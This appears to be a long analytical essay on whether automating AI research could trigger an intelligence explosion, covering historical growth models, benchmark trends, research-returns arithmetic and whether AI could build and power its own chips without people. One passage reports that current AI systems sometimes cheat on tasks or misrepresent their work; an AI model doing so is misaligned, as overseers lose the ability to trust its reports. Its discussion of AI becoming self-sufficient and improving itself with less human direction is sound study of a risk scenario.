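Kremer also used a test that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If population drives technology, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them, and the smallest least. Kremer found this pattern, but the test covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

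His model allowed for families having fewer children once they became rich enough, so it doesn't predict that population growth will accelerate forever. The feedback loop broke because better technology stopped leading to more people. AI could restore the loop, since the number of digital researchers could grow without families having more children. The historical record gives some support to the idea that more researchers produce faster progress, but it doesn't show how well digital researchers would do the job.

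The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that three periods, or modes, of ordinary exponential growth closely matched estimates of world output going back two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every fifteen years once industry was established. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

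"Weakly" is the right word, since he had only two transitions to go on. In his model, growth can be steady for centuries and then change within a few doublings, whereas hyperbolic growth gives some warning because its rate rises steadily. If his model is right, ordinary growth today would be no evidence against a jump.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds randomness to the hyperbolic growth model and fits it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Random shocks compound in this model because a good century leaves a larger economy, which then tends to grow faster in the next. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than the last century of fairly steady growth suggests.

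Others have arrived at similar dates. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* extrapolates a hyperbolic model to a singularity around 2040, and Kurzweil chose 2045. All three extrapolated from much the same history, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. World output grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War and has grown more slowly since the 1970s, whereas hyperbolic growth towards a singularity in the 2040s should have accelerated over that period.

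Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) objects that the older data can't support such conclusions. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, so scholars have estimated it from scattered remains and assumptions about how fast early populations grew. If they fill the gaps with a smooth curve, a curve fitted to their estimates will also be smooth. Garfinkel also argues that a few separate accelerations, such as those brought by farming and industry, could explain the record as well as continuous acceleration could. Suppose output grew by 0.1 per cent a year until 1750 and by 2 per cent a year afterwards. Growth would have been faster when the economy was larger, as hyperbolic growth requires, even though the economy's size didn't cause the change.

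I think, on the evidence, Garfinkel's objection is strongest against the dates and weaker against the general pattern.

 Growth really was far slower ten thousand years ago than it is now, whatever the exact figures, but both shapes agree on that.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of accelerating growth in modern statistics. He argued that acceleration depends on how easily computing and information can replace ordinary labour and materials. If they replace them easily, firms will buy much more computing as it gets cheaper, its share of the economy will rise, and growth will accelerate. If they don't, people will buy only as much computing as they need, spend little on it, and everything else will limit growth. Most of his tests went against a singularity, and the trends that pointed towards one would have taken about a century to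 reach it. His data come from before AI systems could write software or do research, so they are better evidence about earlier computers than about present AI.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" covers a much longer period. He argued that evolution, and later technology, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so the pace keeps increasing. As evidence, he listed milestones from the origin of life to the computer and plotted how long ago each happened against the time until the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line.

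The physicist Theodore Modis objected that the line reflected the choice of milestones. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists compiled by other people, including Modis, and got the same line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but all the compilers might still share a bias toward recent events, which people remember in more detail than distant ones.

A list of events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago has gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A Roman writing in the year 100 could have made the same kind of list and concluded that history was about to reach its climax. Modis fitted an S-curve to his own 28 milestones and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak. Such lists are weak evidence for either a singularity or a slowdown, because they can be used to support both.

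### The shape of AI progress

AI researchers have better data, but only for a few years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In a later analysis (September 2026), it estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

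The index shows one acceleration followed by something close to a straight line. Its points work rather like chess ratings, so a straight line means exponential growth in the odds of success on a given test. Hyperbolic growth in the odds would make the line bend upwards. No bend is visible so far, although AI companies have been giving their models a growing share of research work, but two years of noisy data could hide a gentle one. For now the index looks more like a small-scale version of Hanson's change of mode than like von Foerster's curve.

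METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is more suggestive of hyperbolic growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Doubling times fall under hyperbolic growth, but a single change of pace could also produce these two figures. The 89-day figure also predates a correction that lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.2 months, measured at an 80 per cent success rate.

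The figures rule out growth as steep as the population formula, at least on this scale. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested three years later, at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings, averaging about four and a half months each. With p equal to 2, the eighth doubling would have taken less than a hundredth as long as the first, but doubling times did not shrink nearly that much.

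METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks therefore can't show whether the doubling time is now falling quickly or progress has begun to slow.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, predict a slowdown. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the running total. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave similar dates. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

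The S-curves fit the total much better than an exponential does. But the data, which are supposed to show AI levelling off, fit another formula that Jin and colleagues tested almost as well. That formula comes from research on financial bubbles and describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date. On a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 168.9 on the total count and the S-curves scored 168.6, although its average percentage error was larger. Jin and colleagues didn't try a plain hyperbola.

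Counting AI systems is also a poor way to measure what they can do. A model that can do a week's research counts the same as one that can label photographs, and a company that releases fewer, better models would appear to be slowing down. Their argument about hardware has the same problem. They expect the number of transistors per graphics chip to level off after 2035, but companies can also increase their total computing power by buying more chips.

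The results from 2026 barely test their main forecast, because an S-curve is almost straight near its midpoint. In September 2026, growth on their curve for the current wave is only about 6 per cent below its peak. Their separate curve for systems built by industry has a larger slowdown, with growth peaking in late 2022 and falling by about a third by the same month. Capability hasn't followed that curve, since companies built the models that set the recent records on Epoch AI's index, and those records have kept rising at about the same rate. For all systems together, growth on the fitted curve is about a third below its peak by 2030, when a slowdown should be much easier to tell from noise.

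## Whether AI can do AI research without people

AI companies that hand research over to their own models set up the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and training on existing chips, and the improved AI then makes further improvements. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for considering this loop first. AI systems are quickly getting better at the work, and a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas adding chips usually takes years of construction. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper has more than twenty authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity.

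### One round of the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of computing. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would help. Someone then writes code for a test, runs it on a small model, and decides whether the result is real or a fluke. After many such tests, the company combines the changes that worked and trains the next model.

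People still choose the main questions, but AI now competes with them on smaller choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because the project already provides a goal to judge the step by.

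AI has gone furthest in writing code. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much of the code was worth writing.

The experiments need chips, which are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on the final training of models it released. An AI system can propose far more experiments than the available chips can run, so somebody has to decide which ones to run.

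Judging the results is harder to automate. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But one automated system came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where reviewers can be more lenient than for the main programme.

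People decide whether to train the successor. Training can take three months or more, and it uses chips that the company could have used for something else.

AI has helped with parts of AI research for years. Ord describes systems that found better optimization methods for training neural networks as minor examples of automating the process. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the recent, larger examples as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare them to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Spreadsheets presumably helped people make the next spreadsheet program, but this didn't lead to runaway improvement. Whether AI's help does will depend on how much each improvement contributes to the next, so evidence that AI helps to build AI isn't enough to settle the question.

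### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent in March. "Led" means that Claude worked with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on how well a model can judge its own contribution.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, points out that Anthropic's chart shows no case in which AI completed a research task fully autonomously, although Claude collaborated on or led over 90 per cent of the tasks. The 26 per cent is therefore a figure about human labour and does not show that people have stopped directing a quarter of the research.

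The 26 per cent figure also does not measure speed. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because companies tend to give AI the easy tasks first, or larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, describes these systems as "routinely completing" such tasks. Naam concludes from the companies' data, however, that the tools still need skilled people to set their direction and correct them when they go wrong.

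AI's record is much weaker when it works without human help. Naam reports from OpenAI's data that the company's models succeeded alone 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded alone 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at the same rate on three-hour tasks. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but he argues that this does not fully explain so large a gap, and that real research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

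An AI system can be as useful as an intern on a three-day job and still fail about one time in seven on a job of a few minutes. A human intern with that failure rate would need someone to check their work fairly often, and OpenAI's models evidently do too. If a day's work consisted of 32 such short tasks and any failure ruined the whole day's work, the chance of completing it would be under 1 per cent. In practice the models can recover from some of their mistakes, so the true figure is presumably higher. But a project of several months gives them many more chances to make a mistake they don't notice.

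Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's benchmark that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They call this forecast tentative, and OpenAI's flat figures from real tasks are a good reason to treat it that way.

### When the loop would speed up

Suppose AI does learn to do all the research. We can see whether progress would then accelerate by writing out the standard model of research, with the number of researchers in it:

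dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a company can get out of a given stock of chips. L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the general pace. As before, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and β for ideas getting harder to find.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. Each time A doubles, the harder work would cut this rate by a factor of 2^β if the number of researchers stayed the same. To keep the rate steady, L has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). So each doubling of research effort offsets the added difficulty of λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the research returns, r.

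Once AI does all the work, L rises in proportion to A, which gives the earlier growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is exactly when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, while keeping up the pace of growth requires 1/r of a doubling. If r is above 1, there are more researchers than this requires, so growth accelerates.

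If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.4 and p = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of test for Forethought in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They drew on historical estimates of how software improves as research on it grows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these estimates imply that progress would slow if the human workforce stayed fixed and no other feedback sped it up. Eth and Davidson argued that with automation, progress could plausibly speed up instead, because every gain in efficiency would also add researchers.

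Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is again about 1.4. Chan and colleagues calculate that if software efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about seventeen months.

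Their r is almost the same as in the example above, but growth speeds up much more quickly, because r determines only whether growth accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of four and a half months.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
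| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 31 months |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.15 | never |

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by more than two and a half, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back. The estimate may be this high because the number of chips was growing at the same time as the number of researchers, so it includes some of the chips' effect. If λ is at most 1, as the standard model assumes, the same r gives a tenfold speed-up in about two years or more, which would still be extraordinary.

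It is less certain that r is above 1 than the central estimates suggest. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which the loop slows down. Chan and colleagues also say that growth in chips probably biased the estimates upwards. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when a lot of computing power is available for training, so past software progress might have been slower with a fixed number of chips.

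Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and further training on particular skills. They also count researchers without adjusting for ability, though a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find what one excellent mathematician finds. It is also unclear what A should measure, because the number of digital researchers depends on how much compute a model needs to run, while the existing estimates of r are based on how much compute it takes to train one.

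### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 2000s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced fewer than one approved drug, compared with over forty in the 1950s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder too, and cites chip research, where productivity fell eighteen-fold, as a warning.

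The equation already accounts for the diminishing returns in Thorstad's pond analogy, because β measures how quickly research gets harder. His evidence shows that β is above zero, but the loop fails only if β is larger than λ. His chip example suggests that β is smaller. Researchers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by increasing their effort about eighteenfold. That is slightly more than four doublings of effort for about twenty doublings in transistor count, which makes r about 5, far more than the loop would need. This figure is somewhat too high, because effort here includes spending on equipment as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues note that counting labour alone gives a lower r. But an industry can have severe diminishing returns and still gain several doublings from each doubling of effort.

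Moore's law needed an outside supply of money and people, and Thorstad is right that such a supply can't keep growing eighteen-fold forever. The claim about AI is that the research would generate its own supply. That supply might not be enough if AI research turned out to be more like drug research.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. In one model he criticizes, by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and becomes infinite at eighteen. Such growth has to continue through several orders of magnitude, and we can't infer what r will be after a thousandfold improvement from an estimate based on a few years of AI papers. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and they don't know how far off those limits are. Three or four orders of magnitude is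 a lot to extrapolate from data like these, but their own claim is more modest than the ones Thorstad attacks. A tenfold increase in pace needs only eight or nine doublings of efficiency, a factor of a few hundred.

### Chips, training runs and the last tasks

A digital workforce could number in the millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI has for running models could produce about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives twenty million digital researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at two million to two hundred million. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all of these chips for research, leaving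 none for customers.

However, these researchers would all want chips to run experiments, and the software loop by definition adds none. Economists often measure an input's contribution by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share stayed at a third, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would produce only about 2.2 times as much research effort. The gain would be larger if thinking could easily replace experiments, but if it couldn't replace them at all, most of the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

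Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in wages and chip prices to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, but they had too little data to settle the question. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final training in the same proportion, so each experiment still uses the same fraction of a training run's computing power. However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and millions of digital researchers might learn to do this better.

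There is some evidence that large experiments matter. By one estimate, algorithmic progress has been worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale. Without more chips, the loop might be limited to the slower rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as a possible reply, that companies have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and that they would have a reason to look for different methods if the supply stopped growing. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that such methods exist.

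Tasks that AI can't do, or can't do faster, set another limit. Suppose a full round of the loop takes ten months, and AI takes over the tasks that used to fill nine of them. Even if AI does those tasks instantly, the round still takes one month, so it is at most ten times as fast. If AI does them ten times as fast, the round takes 1.9 months, which is just over five times as fast. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate from r would therefore require cutting the time each round takes by at least nine tenths.

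The last month might consist of people reading results and approving the next step. A company could shorten it by asking fewer people or approving more at once, but would give up some human direction. A training run is harder to shorten. If three of the ten months are a run that nobody can shorten, the generation time cannot fall below three months, which limits the speed-up to a factor of about 3.3, however clever the researchers are. Developers could partly get around this limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with a shorter run.

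The arithmetic assumes that the automated share stays fixed. If AI later takes over nine tenths of the remaining month, the limit rises from ten to a hundred, and another such step raises it to a thousand. A paper by Davidson and colleagues, which covers research on chips as well as software, finds that automation that spreads fast enough can in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite it to support this argument, but admit they have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much these would slow the rest. For now this is an argument that the bottleneck could be temporary, and we would need to know a lot about the last few tasks to say more.

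Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where they can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. Much of AI research allows the same method, since a computer can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. In biology, checking a result can take longer because researchers may have to wait for cells to grow.

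### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The estimates of r apply to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration could already be self-sustaining while people do part of the research, meaning that AI progress speeds up even though the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. They stress that full automation wouldn't guarantee this. In their models, progress could still slow down even if a machine did all the designing, whereas Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

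Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, and so has research effort, so they take r to be about 1. To keep up the pace, each doubling of efficiency must therefore double research effort, which means that each of the 4.5 points must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

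Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If they were right, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

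In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Putting these figures into the same calculation gives only 2 to 4 per cent a point, which would make the loop three and a half to seven times too weak. Naam estimates from his own model that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of the gap between his pessimism and the milder result of Cunningham and colleagues could therefore depend on how far we trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. People are not very good at judging this, since they can easily notice an afternoon that Claude saved and forget one spent finding its mistake.

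The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all the software that goes into a model. With that figure and the same growth in effort, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. Based on Anthropic's survey, the loop would then be just above the threshold. But effort has probably grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than efficiency, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is useful for showing which numbers matter, most of which companies could publish, but it doesn't establish that the loop is safely below the threshold.

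It also describes an average over about a year and a half, and the value of each additional point is probably rising. A language model that can barely finish a paragraph is no use to a researcher, even after it gets somewhat better. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think the same work shows that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam expects very fast progress and eventually even autonomous self-improvement, but he doubts that it will run away without a major new idea.

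Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff have seen more of the unpublished evidence, but they also have more incentive to believe that their employer will soon transform the world.

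Published forecasts can look further apart than they are because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and practised forecasters 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Someone could accept Clark's forecast and either of the others, because a system might build its successor without people but take as long as people did.

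Even real acceleration might be confined to some parts of AI. Suppose two programs each account for half of the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that program almost free, the cost of training falls by about half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think progress may speed up in narrow capabilities, their term for the skills that help to optimize algorithms, before it speeds up in the broader capabilities that most of the economy depends on. In that case AI systems could take over much of AI research and keep improving the programs used to train them, while remaining rather poor at running a hospital or a building site.

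## Whether AI can build and power its own hardware without people

The software loop runs on chips that people made, in buildings that people cool and power. In the 2014 essay for the IEET, Hay argued that this dependence would prevent a singularity.

Hay argues that an AI about as intelligent as a person could improve its own software but not its hardware, because it is a computer and not a robot, so it can think of a better chip but can't make one. Software on unchanged hardware eventually reaches a limit. Computers also age faster than people, so an AI that never moved to a new machine would slow down and deteriorate. Hay concludes that there will be no singularity unless people are willing to help or very capable robots already exist.

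These premises are reasonable, but the conclusion follows only if the limit comes before progress becomes too fast for people to keep up with, and Hay gives no reason to expect that.

### How far existing chips could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much AI software could improve on the same chips. It assumes that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and that training an AI as able as the best humans might at first take 10^29. If calculations in the brain and in training are about equally useful, such an AI would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person.

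People aren't perfect learners either. They spend a small part of their lives studying, often from poor material. Forethought allows a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion for improving on this. The middle of the resulting range is about a trillionfold gain in total.

The range spans a factor of a million, and the assumption that a chip's calculation is worth as much as a brain's is little more than a placeholder. But Hay's argument works only if the limit is close. Accelerating AI research tenfold would require a few-hundredfold improvement, which would still be within the limit even if Forethought's figure were a million times too high. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow the software loop long before then, but that is a different objection from Hay's.

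Wear might not stop an AI quickly either. Suppose a fifth of its remaining chips fail every year, nobody replaces them, and its software becomes twice as efficient each year. After ten years about a tenth of the chips are left, but they do about 110 times as much useful work as the whole set did at the start. Once the software stops improving, the AI's capacity halves about every three years.

Without people, though, the AI would not last ten years. Elias, a blogger, expects that if everyone disappeared, data centres would rust, factories would stop and driverless cars would run low on charge. The electricity would presumably fail long before most of the chips did. So Hay has a good argument that a singularity couldn't last without people or robots, but one could still start in a data centre that people were keeping open for ordinary customers.

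### What the machines need from people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for when this dependence would end. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

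The chip plant, or fab, is one of the hardest parts to copy. According to figures from the construction company Exyte, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, a fab takes about 19 months to complete in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, including permits. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 15,000 to 20,000 years of full-time work for one person. A typical plant contains about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for supplies such as power, water and gases, so there are about 100,000 connections that could leak.

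Some of the 2,000 machines are extremely hard to make. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography systems that print the finest patterns on chips. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and sales of 535 systems that year. ASML spent almost ten years on its newest model. By the count in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, it has delivered only about ten machines of that generation. To copy one, a robot workforce would also have to copy much of what those suppliers do. Otherwise, it would have to find another way to print chips.

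Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz says that Taiwanese builders need less detailed blueprints because they already know each step. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs.

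TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, tried something like a mild version of this experiment when it built its first plants in Arizona. It has over 83,000 employees, 87 per cent of whom work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC found too few skilled workers in Arizona, pushed the expected start of production from late 2024 to 2025, and considered flying in technicians from Taiwan to train the local ones. TSMC has since moved mass production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Workers at a new site can evidently acquire unwritten knowledge, though so far they have learned it from other people.

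A shortage of skilled people may limit chip supply well before anyone tries to make chips without people. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that this shortage would restrict the growth of AI chip manufacturing until 2034, although they still expect room for a large expansion.

A finished data centre needs people too. Technicians replace failed chips, pumps and fans, drivers bring the spare parts, and engineers keep the grid running. Nobody seems to have counted them all. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls.

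It is hard to say how much of this chain runs automatically in 2026, because a machine can do most of a job and still be useless by itself. Lee expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to handle malfunctions. Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares this with farming, where tractors and harvesters do an enormous share of the work, but output would fall to zero if no human could farm.

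In her terms, machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all without people, "parity" when losing the machines would slow production more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when production would go faster without people. She thinks no major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy, though AI research is close. She expects AI production, meaning chips, power and everything else AI runs on, to get there later.

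### A machine that builds itself

The theory of how machines could build their own hardware is older than the microchip. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) recounts that von Neumann asked whether an automaton could build another exactly like itself, and then whether automata could build ever more complicated ones. Exact self-copying seems to face an obstacle, because a machine that builds from a blueprint would need a blueprint of itself that includes the blueprint, which would have to contain a smaller blueprint, and so on without end.

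Von Neumann avoided this by using the blueprint in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the parts of his design as a universal constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The tape describes only the other three parts. The controller first has the constructor read the tape and build the machine it describes. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine gets the copy so that it can repeat the process. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, to direct the building of proteins and as the template for its own copy.

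The constructor can also build other machines if it is given tapes that describe them. A self-reproducing factory could therefore make chips or power stations as well as more factories.

Von Neumann's first model of a self-replicating machine worked in a room full of parts, according to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017). In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) designed a simple self-replicating mechanical system from six types of small machine, all made from five types of block. The logic of self-replication is simple when someone supplies the blocks. For AI, the parts would include wafers, motors and lithography lenses, which other factories would have to make.

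A machine system that could reproduce itself would have to be a large part of an industrial economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine many factories that together produce everything the group needs, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They don't expect any single robot to be able to copy itself.

### The hardware loop

The hardware loop has two parts, better chip technology and faster chip production by robots. They differ in how long each round takes and how far they could go. Forethought compares both with the software loop.

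| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would speed up by itself | Possible gain in useful computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit out plants and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new plants | 80% | 10^5 |

The percentages are rough guesses and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The gains are based on physics. Current chips do about 10^13 calculations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, would allow about 3 × 10^19 on ordinary designs. For chip production, AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about a hundredfold from its current level of at most a few tenths of a per cent, and solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these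 would give AI up to 300,000 times as much power.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to speed up because it needs no discoveries to keep going. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots a year, the growth exponent p is 1 and growth is exponential. If experience also makes robots cheaper to build, p rises above 1. In software, by contrast, research may get harder too quickly for the loop to speed up. Scarce raw materials could also keep the robot loop from speeding up, but Forethought argues that innovation has usually more than made up for scarcity.

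Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to have three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps twice as much as average ones, and the best firms about three times as much as average firms. If AI brought all workers and firms up to those levels, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI doubled the manual workforce, physical output could rise about tenfold. This estimate assumes that the three gains don't overlap and that people can follow a machine's instructions all day without getting worse at the job.

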